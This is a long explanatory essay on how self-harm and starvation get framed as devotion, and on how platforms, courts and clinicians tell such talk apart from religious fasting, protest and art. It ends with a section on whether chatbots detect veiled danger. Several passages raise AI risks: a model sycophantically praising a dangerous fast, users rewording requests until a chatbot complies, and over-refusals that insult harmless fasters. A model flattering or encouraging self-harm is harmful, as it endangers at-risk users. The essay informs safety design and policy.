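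The result for religion may have a simpler explanation. The hashtags searched included the ordinary word for fasting, which churchgoers and dieters also use, and "fast" was one of the keywords. A post inviting a congregation to a day of prayer and fasting could match both. The requirement that posts present pro-ana practices as valuable should have excluded it, but the article doesn't explain how this was judged.

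The article also lists "fasting" as an example of religious wording. If the program counted it as religious, selecting posts by the fasting hashtag added religious words to the hashtags being analyzed. The published figures imply roughly 600 religious words across all the hashtags, or one for every four posts. The fasting hashtag could account for all of them if a quarter of the posts carried it.

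Elrod and Trifonopoulos also looked for phrases that were unusually common in the posts compared with 36 billion words of web text. Three of the 11 phrases they report are religious. One joins prayer and fasting (28 occurrences), another adds a reference to Luke (24), and the third strings together four words about fraternity, family, friends and ministry (12). They read the third as a sign that pro-ana identity has entered campus ministries. But a campus ministry announcing a fast could produce the same string, and the 12 occurrences may well come from one account posting the same text repeatedly.

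Even if none of these phrases overlap, they occur only 64 times in 2,396 posts. The comparison with web text also has a problem, because the published table gives a web count of zero for all 11 phrases. It is hard to believe that 36 billion words include no mention of a prayer fast, so the zeros probably reflect how the researchers processed or looked up the phrases.

Some pro-ana members use religious language. Tragantzopoulou and colleagues found the psalms on websites, and Osler and Krueger describe creeds and lists of commandments. It is still uncertain how common this language is and whether a given person means it. Elrod and Trifonopoulos acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish sincere spiritual practice from language used to show membership in the group. They could test their main finding by removing the fasting hashtag, counting how many accounts produced the religious phrases,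 and having people read a sample of the posts.

### When someone else demands the injury

Some children speak of devotion because someone else has forced the language on them. In September 2023 the FBI warned about violent online groups that seek out minors on messaging platforms. The groups use threats, blackmail and manipulation to make children injure themselves on camera or produce sexual images. Members then circulate the recordings, which gives them further means of blackmail. In a second warning, in March 2025, the FBI said that victims are typically between 10 and 17 years old and that abusers often begin by building a friendship or a romance.

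An abuser in that position can call the injury a proof of love or loyalty, and a child may repeat the phrase to others. The child may half believe it because they were lonely before the abuser appeared. In writing, the phrase can look just like a pro-ana member's vow, but the child is a victim of a crime. The clearest difference is that someone else chooses the act, wants evidence of it and threatens the child for refusing. A listener who tries to change the child's beliefs about self-injury would miss the person making the threats, and the child may not mention that person for fear of what the group will publish.

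Ordinary communities aren't always easy to tell apart from coercive ones. The coaches that Tragantzopoulou and colleagues describe promised to hurt people who had sought them out. An adult who asks for harsh treatment differs from a child being blackmailed, but someone who agreed at the start may later be too afraid to stop.

### What membership does to people

Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause, because the researcher decides who sees what. Elrod and Trifonopoulos cite one by Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in which a few minutes of pro-anorexia videos on TikTok made viewers less satisfied with their bodies and more accepting of conventional beauty standards. Firkins (2017), in *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age*, reviews older experiments alongside observational research and concludes that pro-ana sites can maintain or worsen eating problems and obstruct recovery. The TikTok experiment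 doesn't show that the effect lasts or makes anyone ill, though, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a pro-ana forum for a year to test this.

Studies of real users cover longer periods, but those users chose to visit the sites. *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females* describes research in which teenagers who sought sensations online, or were less inhibited there, were more likely to have come across such sites. If these teenagers later do worse than others, the sites may not be the reason. Lerman and colleagues say they have no evidence that joining pro-anorexia conversations causes an eating disorder or makes one worse. They still consider the communities harmful, because treating disordered eating as normal could delay recovery.

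*Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* cites two recent systematic reviews that found harm from both viewing and sharing images of self-injury, which could reinforce the behavior. It also notes that much of the research on social media and self-harm relies on self-reports, and that social media can help some people recover.

Members mostly describe the communities as helpful. Coulson, Bullock and Rodham (2017), in *Exploring the Therapeutic Affordances of Self-Harm Online Support Communities*, surveyed 94 people in self-harm support communities, who reported several benefits, including connection with others. Gradin Franzén and Gottzén cite a survey of 102 members of a self-harm discussion group. Most said taking part had made their self-injury less frequent and less severe, while 10 said they were injuring themselves more. One of Ward's participants said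 other members had taught her to be safer and told her not to go to extremes.

Surveys like these reach current members of a community. They are likely to miss people who left because it was making them worse, and they cannot include people who died. In *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm*, Abou Seif, John-Baptiste Bastien and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on peer support outside clinics and noted that little was known about whether it improved outcomes or what risks it carried.

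The same replies may both help and harm. Lerman and colleagues found that posts in eating-disorder communities, including the pro-anorexia clusters, expressed more sadness, fear and anger than posts elsewhere, while the replies expressed more joy and love. A warm reply to a frightened person is kind, but if that person has just described starving, it also rewards them for starving, and they are likely to return for more replies. Several of Lavis's informants valued the sites because they felt understood there at their lowest moments, while one said that people who used the sites wanted support to continue with the illness.

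The 27 young women in *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm* said that peers who had been through the same thing eased their shame and isolation. But in online spaces without moderators, they saw self-harm become normal, glamorous and competitive.

Leaving a pro-ana site doesn't always mean getting better. Firkins interviewed six women who had once used these sites regularly. Most often they left because they wanted to recover, but for a small number, leaving was a sign that things were getting worse. In most of the recovery accounts, the women had strengthened other parts of their identity and found support elsewhere. Six interviews aren't enough to tell which of these came first, but the pattern makes sense if the community had been giving them both an identity and company.

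Osler and Krueger draw on Nguyen's account of how people leave echo chambers. In Nguyen's view, a member has to set aside old assumptions and begin trusting people outside the group, which few manage alone. An outsider can help, but has to win the member's trust first.

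## What platforms learned from moderating this language

Social media companies were trying to separate praise of self-harm from ordinary talk about it long before chatbots faced the problem. Many of their rules on eating disorders go back to 2012. That February, a Huffington Post writer described the eating-disorder blogs on Tumblr. Other publications picked up the story, and by May Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced restrictions. Gerrard's *Beyond the hashtag* (2018) describes how those restrictions worked and how people got around them.

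### From a written rule to a decision

Moderation usually has four steps. The company writes a rule, and software or users flag posts that may break it. A human reviewer decides the doubtful cases. The company then removes the post, puts a warning in front of it or offers help.

All three platforms prohibited content that would "glorify", "promote" or "encourage" eating disorders, but Gerrard found no clear definition of these words. Someone who writes that fasting has made them pure is describing themselves, but they may also be promoting the fast, depending on who reads the post and what state that reader is in. Nobody can know this when writing the rule.

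Word lists work best on the names groups give themselves. But language that valorizes self-harm is mostly ordinary words such as "offering", "clean" and "discipline", and a platform that blocked those words would also block posts from churches and gyms.

Human reviewers understand context better, but they had only a few seconds for each post. Gerrard says it took her a long time to learn the signals in the posts she studied. Some users, for instance, listed a target weight in their profile. People on fitness accounts do the same, so a reviewer would have to work out whether the weight was dangerous.

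Pictures are no easier to moderate than words. Pinterest's guidelines included a photograph of a slender woman as an example of acceptable content, because its focus was on nutrition and fitness. In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, Gerrard asks what would happen if Pinterest removed the caption and showed the same body in black and white, a common style in eating-disorder communities. The caption called the meals a way of life, which is close to what pro-ana members say about anorexia. Software has since become much better at identifying what is in a photograph, but that doesn't settle whether the photograph promotes starvation.

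The last step can fail even when the first three succeed. Tumblr let people search for any term and showed a support message before the results, but users could scroll past the message. When Gerrard chose to follow bulimia as a topic, Tumblr displayed its support message and, directly below it, an automated promise of all the best things about bulimia.

### What happened when Instagram restricted the tags

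In 2016, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech published the best-known study of a word list. They analyzed 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder Instagram posts from between 2011 and 2014. During that period Instagram blocked searches for some tags and put a content advisory in front of others.

Instagram users responded to the bans by misspelling the tags, for example by swapping a vowel or doubling a letter, and the misspellings became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the groups that used the altered tags. Posts with these tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

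According to the full headline of that announcement, banning words also makes things worse, but the data don't establish this. People who bother to learn a new spelling are probably the most committed. Suppose 100 people use a tag and 20 of them are severely ill. If a ban drives away 60 of the others, half of the remaining 40 are severely ill, although nobody's health has changed. The study didn't include a similar platform without a ban, so it can't separate this sorting effect from real deterioration. Even if sorting fully explains the results, the people in most danger had moved to tags where Instagram's advisory no longer appeared.

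In *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) tracked the spellings across more than two million Instagram posts. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme spellings, and those who did tended to stay longer. This reverses the usual pattern, in which new members gradually pick up a group's language. It suggests that the spellings had come to signal membership as well as evade the ban, so people might have kept using them even if the ban had been lifted.

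Chancellor suggested that Instagram let people search for the tags but first show them links to help organizations. Chancellor also suggested that the search box offer recovery-related terms instead of similar tags. Gerrard's experience on Tumblr is a reason to be cautious about the first idea. The second seems more promising because it changes what people find next without asking them to stop and read a message. Neither idea had been tested when Chancellor proposed it.

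### Posts without a tag

Most of the posts Gerrard studied had no tag to block. She looked for Instagram accounts whose names or profiles contained a pro-eating-disorder term, since the platform restricted searches for tags but not for people. She found 96 accounts, 74 of them public, and coded 1,612 of their posts by hand. On Tumblr she coded 20 posts from each of 50 users.

| Platform | Posts coded | Posts with at least one hashtag |
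|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,612 | 561 (35%) |
| Tumblr | 1,000 | 218 (22%) |
| Both | 2,612 | 779 (30%) |

A filter that read only tags would have had no tags to read in 70% of these posts. That share can't be applied to everyone who writes about eating disorders, because Gerrard found the Instagram accounts through signals in their profiles, and someone who has already put a signal there has less need of a tag.

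Many profiles also carried what Gerrard calls "disclaimers of denial", statements that the account did not promote anything or was only for the owner's personal use. She reads them partly as messages to moderators. Some may have been true, and people also had reason to avoid the stigma of the label. Either way, the wording follows the platforms' own distinction between promoting an eating disorder and having one. Once a company publishes that distinction, people can learn to word their profiles to stay within the rules.

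### Praise, confession, news and art

Platforms allow some content about self-harm. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, barred people in its 2025 Community Standards from "intentionally or unintentionally" celebrating or promoting suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. It allowed them to discuss their experiences, raise awareness and seek support. YouTube's 2025 policy banned videos that promote or glorify these acts but allowed educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. In 2023, YouTube had already banned eating-disorder content that viewers might imitate, while keeping videos about recovery and restricting some of them to adults.

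Meta judges a post by its likely effect on viewers. Its rule includes the word "unintentionally", so a post can break it even if the writer wanted only to be understood. YouTube gives more weight to context the creator supplies, such as an interview with a doctor or a narrator who explains the danger.

News organizations and filmmakers can easily supply such context, but a person describing their own fast usually can't, and they have no reason to add a warning if they see the fast as an offering. Their post both discloses self-harm, which the rules permit, and celebrates it, which the rules forbid. The exception for art raises a different problem, because someone who presents an injury as a composition is claiming the exception for what puts them in danger.

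A rule would fit these cases better if it treated first-person praise of self-harm as a sign of risk as well as an offence against other users. The platform could stop recommending the post to strangers and still send its writer a personal offer of help.

### Molly Russell and recommended content

Molly Russell was 14 when she died in London in November 2017. The inquest concluded on 30 September 2022 that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content.

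In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022), the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, found that algorithms had led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text about self-harm, suicide or other bleak subjects, some of which Molly Russell had not requested. Some of the content romanticized self-harm, and other posts discouraged people from talking to anyone who might help. Walker concluded that this material had probably worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

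That phrase is a legal threshold and doesn't mean that the content was the main cause. An inquest into one death also can't show how often such content does harm. But the coroner's account of the mechanism agrees with what Gerrard saw. She received almost daily emails from Pinterest recommending material related to eating disorders, though she hadn't posted anything or engaged with other users. Pinterest also suggested searches about death and suicide alongside that material. Tag restrictions had made the posts harder to search for, but the recommendation system still delivered them.

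Walker recommended that the government consider age checks, separate platforms for children and adults, and an independent regulator. The judiciary's page on the case, *Molly Russell* (2022), includes replies from Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the government. A year later, *Preventable Yet Pervasive* (2023), by the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly's memory, reported that distressing material was still easy to find. Its summary opens with a comment a teenage boy left under a TikTok post about suicidal thoughts, saying that his feed knew him better than his parents did.

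His comment helps explain why people disagree about removal. At the inquest, Meta's head of health and wellbeing policy, Elizabeth Lagone, defended much of the material Molly had seen, saying it let people express themselves and look for help. Gerrard, who does not defend the platforms, also values eating-disorder communities as places where people can escape stigma, and objects to calling them simply good or bad. The coroner's findings support the case for removal, because Molly was a depressed child who took in a great deal of this material, and some of it pushed her away from the people who could have helped.

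These positions conflict less than they seem to, since much of the harm that Walker described came from repeated recommendations. A platform can stop recommending a post to a 14-year-old and leave it visible to the few people its author wrote it for. The conflict remains for posts that praise or teach self-harm to willing readers. Removing them may protect a newcomer but cut off someone whose only company is in that group, and neither the tag studies nor the inquest measured which happens more often.

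### What the law forbids and whether it reaches chatbots

Since 31 January 2024, section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* has made it a crime in the UK to encourage or assist serious self-harm through a communication or publication. The message must be capable of doing so, and the sender must intend it to. The maximum sentence is five years. "Serious" means grievous bodily harm in most of the UK and severe injury in Scotland, and several smaller acts can together meet that threshold. The definition also covers omissions, so it appears to include a dangerous refusal to eat.

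Under the Online Safety Act, a person can be guilty of encouraging self-harm even if nobody is hurt, and forwarding someone else's post can be enough. Threats and pressure count as encouragement, so the offence can cover groups that blackmail children into injuring themselves. Olliers Solicitors' *A Legal First Under the Online Safety Act* describes the first person charged, a man who had urged a vulnerable woman on Telegram to harm herself and attempt suicide. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced in July 2025.

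The intent requirement protects most people who glorify their own self-harm. For example, someone who calls their fast holy but doesn't want anyone to copy it commits no offence, although the post might break Meta's rules.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a broader offence that covers any act of encouragement or assistance, not just communications. The official text still marks the offence as not in force. It will repeal section 184 when it takes effect.

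Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that services covered by the law must protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from other harmful material. The government has also introduced regulations that make encouraging serious self-harm a "priority offence", according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Encouraging or assisting serious self-harm to be a 'priority offence'*. Companies must therefore try to keep such content from appearing at all. For children, the Act also covers content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, whatever its author intended.

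Many chatbots fall outside these duties. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) lists three conditions that together exempt a chatbot: users can interact only with the bot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it doesn't generate pornography. The duties may therefore cover a chatbot that searches the web but not one that answers only from its training.

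The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, gave the government the power to close this gap, but the gap will remain until new regulations follow. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Reuters reported the plan the same day in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026).

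The proposal covers only illegal content, a limit that Baroness Kidron had objected to in the House of Lords in March. According to Parallel Parliament's record, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she complained that the government's amendment failed to address harms to children. She also pointed out that the police don't recognize a chatbot as a person, so when one entraps a child they have no perpetrator to pursue. In another debate on the bill in April, a minister replied that regulations would let the government consult experts and produce effective, targeted rules.

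Kidron's objection is strong for valorizing language, because the self-harm offence depends on intent. Under the Online Safety Act, companies assessing content that a bot generates must consider the state of mind of whoever controls the bot. If a model praises a dangerous fast out of sycophancy, its developer almost certainly didn't intend the harm. The reply might therefore not count as illegal content even after the extension, unless the new regulations change that test. The children's duties, which don't depend on intent, would fit the problem better.

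California regulates companion chatbots through SB 243, in effect since January 2026. An operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. People injured by a violation can sue. The law leaves the company to decide whether someone who speaks of a sacrifice has expressed a suicidal thought, and it doesn't mention eating disorders.

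China's rules on human-like AI services come closest to naming language that presents self-harm as admirable. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft would have barred providers from generating content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. That wording would cover a chatbot's praise of self-harm even if nobody meant any harm. The draft also called for a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly said they intended to attempt suicide or self-harm. A user who described the plan only as a duty, without saying what it was, might not have triggered the handover.

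### What carries over to a chatbot

Chatbot developers can expect the same problem with word lists. A model that reacts only to certain terms will miss people who use others. Chatbot users don't need a community to agree on a new spelling, because each person can reword a request until the model answers it. Companies that rely on helpline messages can also expect some users to treat those messages the way Tumblr's users could treat its support message.

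A chatbot can ask questions, which gives it a large advantage over a reviewer who has only a few seconds and a single post. If someone writes that they are fasting to become clean, the model can ask how they feel physically and whether anyone knows about the fast. The answers may distinguish an ordinary religious observance from an emergency, which no rule about the word "clean" could do. But people learn which answers end a conversation, just as they learned to write disclaimers in their profiles, so a reassuring reply is only partial evidence that they are safe.

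Platforms' rules against promoting self-harm are a poor fit for chatbot conversations, because they exist mainly to protect other readers and a private message to a chatbot has none. A user's praise of self-harm is information about that user, which would be lost if the model deleted the message or refused to discuss it.

On a platform, other users write most of the encouragement to self-harm, and the company decides whether to host and recommend it. A chatbot could write that encouragement itself, to someone already at risk. Tumblr's automated note about bulimia was an early, crude example of software responding with approval to something it had failed to recognize as dangerous. The note's wording was always the same, so an engineer could correct it permanently, but a language model writes a new reply each time, so developers have to test its behavior over many conversations.

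Private conversations with a chatbot also lack some of a platform's safeguards. A friend who sees a worrying post can report it or call the person who wrote it, but nobody else sees a chatbot conversation unless the user shares it or the company has a system for alerting someone.

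## Telling self-harm from religious practice, art and protest

Asking someone about their fast helps only if the listener knows which answers are worrying. The act alone seldom shows whether it is self-harm, because people have long hurt and starved themselves for reasons their communities respected.

Di Cioccio (2013), in *Bodies under siege*, interviewed Armando Favazza, the American psychiatrist who made the best-known distinction between self-injury as a symptom and as a custom. His interest began in 1980 with a 17-year-old who had injured herself hundreds of times. Psychiatrists at the time usually explained such injuries as a weakened form of suicide, which made no sense to him. He was also reading about Moroccan healers who wounded themselves in a ceremony for the sick, and began to wonder whether self-injury could serve a positive purpose.

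Favazza holds that self-injury differs from culturally sanctioned body modification because it is often impulsive or compulsive and comes from morbid motives, usually alongside a diagnosable mental illness. Rituals that alter the body mostly aim at spirituality, healing or social order. But he also thinks that people who injure themselves may be seeking the same things, so their stated purpose doesn't show whether the act is a ritual or a symptom. It matters more whether an impulse or compulsion is driving them to do it.

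Favazza's distinction works less well for starvation, because a person can plan a dangerous fast as carefully as a monk plans a safe one. He says that lasting anorexia is only partly related to self-injury because it isn't impulsive.

### Whose approval counts

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, proposes criteria for non-suicidal self-injury disorder. Merck Manuals' *Nonsuicidal Self-Injury* explains that the disorder is still a "condition for further study" and not formally recognized. To meet the criteria, a person must have damaged their own body on five or more days within a year, without suicidal intent, expecting relief, a good feeling or the end of a conflict with someone. The behavior must also cause significant distress or get in the way of daily life.

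Criterion D excludes anything "socially sanctioned". The podcast The Psychology of Self-Injury gives the criterion's examples as piercing, tattooing and religious or cultural ritual.

*Nail-biting, scab-picking, and tattooing as nonsuicidal self-injury (NSSI)* (2020) challenges this exclusion with three case studies, one of them about tattooing. In each case, the person's intention, the function of the act and the resulting distress fitted the proposed disorder, but criterion D ruled out the diagnosis. The researchers want the criterion revised or removed. Three cases chosen to challenge the criterion can't show how often it wrongly rules out a diagnosis, but they do show that a socially accepted act can serve as self-injury.

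*Non-suicidal self-injury and emotion regulation* reproduces an earlier draft of the criteria. The test in that draft was whether the person's purposes were socially sanctioned, while the test in the published version is whether the behavior is. The draft seems better on this point, because a society that accepts tattooing may not accept getting a tattoo in order to be hurt.

Neither version specifies whose approval counts. If any group's approval were enough, starvation would count as a sanctioned practice on a pro-ana forum. One difference between established traditions and such forums is that the traditions usually limit what they require. Islam, for example, excuses people who are ill from the Ramadan fast, while the pro-ana sites described earlier told people to punish themselves for eating.

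Clinicians mostly tell self-harm from religious practice, art and protest by asking the person about the act. Continued Psychology, a training provider, recommends using the cultural interview in DSM-5 to find out how the person's culture sees it. *A review and update of the Health of the Nation Outcome Scales*, which revised a widely used clinical rating scale, left ritual self-flagellation to the judgment of a culturally competent clinician. Neither source offers a rule that a developer could copy into a system prompt.

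Criterion D doesn't cover fasting. A guide for medical professionals from Self-Injury Outreach and Support excludes eating disorders from self-injury because the harm they do is indirect, so a dangerous fast needs a separate test.

### Religious fasting and the medieval saints

Most religious fasts are harmless, and the usual way to identify harmful ones is to ask about weight. *Eat, pray, love*, a study of disordered eating, found more purging, restriction and binge eating among people who also used a religious fast to control their weight than among non-religious people or religious people who didn't use fasting this way. The researchers conclude that religiosity is not itself a risk factor, and they describe the people with both motives as "not completely genuine" in their intentions. That seems unfair, since a person can sincerely want both to please God and to be thinner.

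Asking about weight would also miss some people. Davis and Nguyen (2014), in *A Case Study of Anorexia Nervosa Driven by Religious Sacrifice*, describe an elderly woman whose anorexia began at 13, while she was studying to be a nun in a convent without mirrors. She said that she had restricted her food to come closer to God and in the hope of becoming a saint, with no thought of being thin or attractive. This is a single case, told from memory many decades later. Laufer, Herman and colleagues (2023), in *Anorexia nervosa and unspecified restricting-type eating disorder in Jewish ultra-orthodox religious males*, report severe physical and psychological harm from restrictive eating disorders in another devout community. *Internalization of Appearance Ideals and Not Religiosity* cites researchers who think that religious fasts may trigger, disguise or worsen disordered eating.

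Historians have debated the same question about medieval women who starved themselves in the name of God, a practice called *anorexia mirabilis*, or miraculous lack of appetite. The usual example is Catherine of Siena, a 14th-century lay member of the Dominican order. *René Girard and the Mimetic Nature of Eating Disorders* summarizes the dispute. Rudolph Bell saw continuity between holy fasting and modern anorexia. Caroline Walker Bynum objected that this forces a modern idea of disease onto a society that regarded extreme fasting as a legitimate form of piety. Rebecca Lester later suggested that the two approaches could work together, because she thought Bell's focus on individual psychology and Bynum's focus on culture were each too narrow.

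The case of the woman from the convent supports Lester's position, because she took her reason for fasting from her religion and also developed an illness that doctors recognize. Bynum's warning still applies to anyone diagnosing Catherine six centuries later. But Bell and Bynum disagree about why the women starved, and a chatbot does not need to settle that question to tell a person who feels faint to see a doctor.

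### The Jain fast to death

Santhara, also called sallekhana, is a Jain vow to give up food and then water until death. According to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Santhara*, about 200 people reportedly take it each year, because of very old age or a fatal illness. In *Nikhil Soni V/s Union of India* (2015), India's Rajasthan High Court considered whether the practice is suicide.

A Jain organization answered the petition with a list of eight features of suicide, including emotional stress, feelings of disgrace, fear or hatred, a wish to escape something, and acting suddenly and in secret. It argued that none of these apply to someone who takes the vow to fast. Jain scripture allows the fast only in unavoidable calamity, severe drought, old age or incurable disease. The person should first give up their attachments, forgive others and discuss the vow frankly with a religious teacher. During the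 fast, they must not wish for death to come quickly.

Some items on the list are weak. The claim that suicide has nothing to do with religion assumes the point in dispute, and requiring suicide to be sudden would exclude any slow death by starvation. Distress, escape and secrecy are more useful, because a listener can ask about each one and the answer could be yes or no.

The judges ruled against the practice on other grounds, finding that the fast was not essential to the Jain religion and that freedom of religion could not in any case include a right to take one's own life. They ordered the state to treat the fast as suicide, which was a crime. The Supreme Court then suspended the ruling.

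Critics can also use Jains' own conditions to challenge a case. The Week's *Death of 3-year-old girl due to 'Santhara'* (2025) describes a petition over a three-year-old with a brain tumor who died after her parents had her take the santhara vow. The petitioner's lawyer argued that the practice requires the person's consent, which a child that young cannot give. The parents said that a monk had inspired them and that she was very ill and struggling to eat and drink.

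The Jain side offered openness as proof that the fast is not suicide, but openness can also pressure people to start or continue it. In June 2026, thousands of devotees came to see a monk begin the vow under a senior monk's guidance, as Ramakrishnan reports in *Jain Monk Kshapakraj Munishri Shrutasagarji Maharaj Begins 'Yam Sallekhana'*. A columnist who had once admired the custom explains in Open's *Death of a Child* why he changed his mind. He wrote the piece after a 13-year-old died from a different religious fast. He fears that the community's admiration draws in people who lack the will for the Jain fast, and that a public vow is hard to take back.

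A chatbot can recognize danger without deciding whether santhara, the Jain vow to fast until death, is suicide. A healthy 25-year-old who says they have begun the vow alone in their apartment, with no teacher, doesn't meet the tradition's own conditions, and a Jain monk should be as alarmed as a psychiatrist.

### Hunger strikes

Doctors who treat hunger strikers have the most developed procedure for telling a protest from a wish to die. Reyes (2007), in *Force-Feeding and Coercion*, states that hunger strikers are not suicidal. The Irish prisoners who died in 1981 wanted the British government to meet their demands and were willing to die if it refused. Reyes says doctors should treat a depressed or suicidal prisoner as a medical case, not as a hunger striker.

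The distinction between protest and suicidal intent isn't always this clear. Reyes concedes later in the same article that some hunger strikers may want to die because they see their situation as hopeless. *Redesigning Prison Healthcare* adds that a psychiatric diagnosis doesn't by itself make someone incapable of deciding to refuse food, so a striker may be depressed and still be sincere in the protest.

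The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017) requires doctors to assess whether a hunger striker can make an informed decision and to check that they understand what fasting may do to them. Doctors must also ask every day whether the person wants to continue. They must hold these conversations in private, because other prisoners, the authorities or the family may be putting pressure on the person. Reyes gives the example of the strikes in Turkey around 2000, where it was not always clear whether prisoners had volunteered or others had put them forward.

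A hunger striker can eat once the government concedes, but *Problems of Control*, on mental capacity in English law, describes research in which people with anorexia had great difficulty eating even if they wanted to. One court found that a patient could not validly refuse treatment because her illness created a compulsion to refuse it.

The sharpest dispute is over what doctors may do to a hunger striker who is competent and close to death. The World Medical Association forbids force-feeding in all cases. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted it when it saves a life, according to *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017). In July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered daily monitoring of Sonam Wangchuk, an activist on hunger strike, and any treatment his doctors thought necessary. Police moved him to a hospital two days later (Sinha, *Right to life vs right to protest*, 2026).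 His wife asked the court to transfer him, but the judge declined to intervene and saw no sign of force, according to SahilOnline's *Delhi High Court declines plea to intervene in Sonam Wangchuk’s treatment* (2026). The order Sinha quotes refers to his failing health and does not question his motives or sanity.

### Body modification, performance and writing

People who modify their bodies have long objected to psychiatrists who treat them as patients. The third edition of Favazza's *Bodies under Siege* ends with an epilogue by Fakir Musafar, a well-known practitioner of body modification, about his own experience. By Favazza's test, a person who can choose a design, wait a month and change their mind is not acting on a compulsion. The 2020 tattooing case shows why it is still worth asking someone what they get from the pain.

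Performance art is harder to tell from self-harm, because the published examples of socially sanctioned acts don't mention it. Artists have endangered themselves in front of audiences since at least the 1970s. A planned piece usually has an end and people nearby who can stop it, unlike an injury that someone inflicts alone in a bedroom and later calls a piece. But an artist may also go further than they intended because people are watching, which is the same problem the columnist saw in public vows.

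Writing fiction or poetry doesn't physically injure anyone, so any danger lies in the writer's life or in the effect on readers. *Reading Disorders* argues that Marya Hornbacher's memoir of anorexia links the illness to talent and achievement so favorably that readers may struggle to stay detached. A dark poem is weak evidence about its writer, since poets have always written about death and most of them were in no danger at the time.

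A chatbot helping with a story about self-harm can watch for the point where the questions stop being about the story. A novelist needs to know what a character feels and what the family finds out afterward. If the character has the writer's own job and children, and the writer asks whether the character's plan would work in real life, the chatbot should set the draft aside and ask how the writer is doing.

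### What a chatbot can ask

Six signs recur in these disputes, and each of them has an innocent version.

| Sign | When it can be innocent | What a chatbot can ask | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Someone collects tattoos over many years | Has this become stricter or more frequent than you planned? | What happened before the conversation |
| Secrecy | The Gospel of Matthew tells Christians to fast without showing it | Does anyone who might object know about this? | Whether those people know the whole story |
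| Inability to stop | A person keeps a vow but could break it | Could you eat today if a doctor told you to? | Whether the person could really do it |
| Medical danger | Hunger is normal in a short fast | Have you felt faint? Are you ill, pregnant or on medication? | Blood tests, heart rhythm, weight |
| Isolation | Monks and hermits withdraw under a rule | Have you stopped seeing people you used to see? | Who is actually around |
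| No support from the tradition | A convert may not have found a teacher yet | Does your priest, imam or teacher know, and do they agree? | Whether the adviser exists or gives sound advice |

The signs come from diagnostic criteria, court cases and medical ethics. They are sensible things to ask about, but they are not a validated score.

Medical danger calls for action even if every other sign is reassuring. The other signs mostly help a model decide what else to say, such as whether to suggest that the person talk to their imam or to ask them directly about suicide.

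The question about stopping is probably the most informative of the remaining questions. People keeping an ordinary religious fast can usually say at once what would make them break it. Someone who says they would be ashamed to stop, or that they have tried and couldn't, is describing something close to what the English courts found in anorexia.

A prison doctor can send everybody else out of the room, but a chatbot cannot detect whether someone else is reading the screen or telling the user what to type. If a teenager says that a spiritual teacher requires a fast, the teacher's influence may be the problem, as it is with groups that blackmail children into hurting themselves.

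### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations about fasting involve danger, and that a detector catches 90% of those. No one has measured the real figures. The share of flagged conversations that involve danger then depends heavily on how often the detector wrongly flags the other 99,000.

| | 5% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
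| Correct alarms | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 48% |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 100 | 100 |

If a detector wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless conversations, about 85% of its alarms would still be false, because harmless fasts are so common.

The share of correct alarms would also vary over the year. If harmless conversations tripled during Ramadan while the dangerous ones stayed at 1,000, the first detector would raise 14,850 false alarms, and only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Most of the extra false alarms would flag Muslims keeping an ordinary fast. A detector that treated the word "fasting" as a warning would do even worse, because keyword matching also picks up harmless uses, which may be how prayer announcements got into Elrod and Trifonopoulos's sample.

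Whether a false alarm matters depends on how the model responds. The first detector flags 5.5 people who are not in danger for each person who is. If the model responds with a refusal or a paragraph about eating disorders, those people have some reason to feel insulted and may stop mentioning their religion, whereas a friendly question about how they are feeling takes only a few seconds to answer. A developer whose model starts with a question can therefore use a more sensitive detector than one whose model starts with a crisis message.

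Suppose, again for illustration, that 80% of the 900 people in danger give a worrying answer, as do 5% of the 4,950 others. That makes 720 people in danger and about 248 who are not. A model that urged all of them to get medical or crisis help would be right about 74% of the time, up from 15% before they answered.

But the other 180 people in danger would have said they were fine. If the model treats a reassuring answer as final, it now misses 280 of the original 1,000 instead of 100. It can miss fewer of them by keeping track of why it asked and asking again if the person later mentions feeling faint.

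## Whether models recognize danger in indirect or approving language

A model can ask a good follow-up question only if it detects possible danger in the message. Most tests of this make the danger harder to detect by having the user hint, use slang, or ask for information without saying why. A few include users who sound pleased with what they are doing, but none of the tests covered here varies the approving language while keeping everything else the same. There is reasonable evidence that many models miss danger when a user hides it, but almost no evidence on whether a user's approval leads them to overlook danger the user has stated openly.

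### The same story told openly and indirectly

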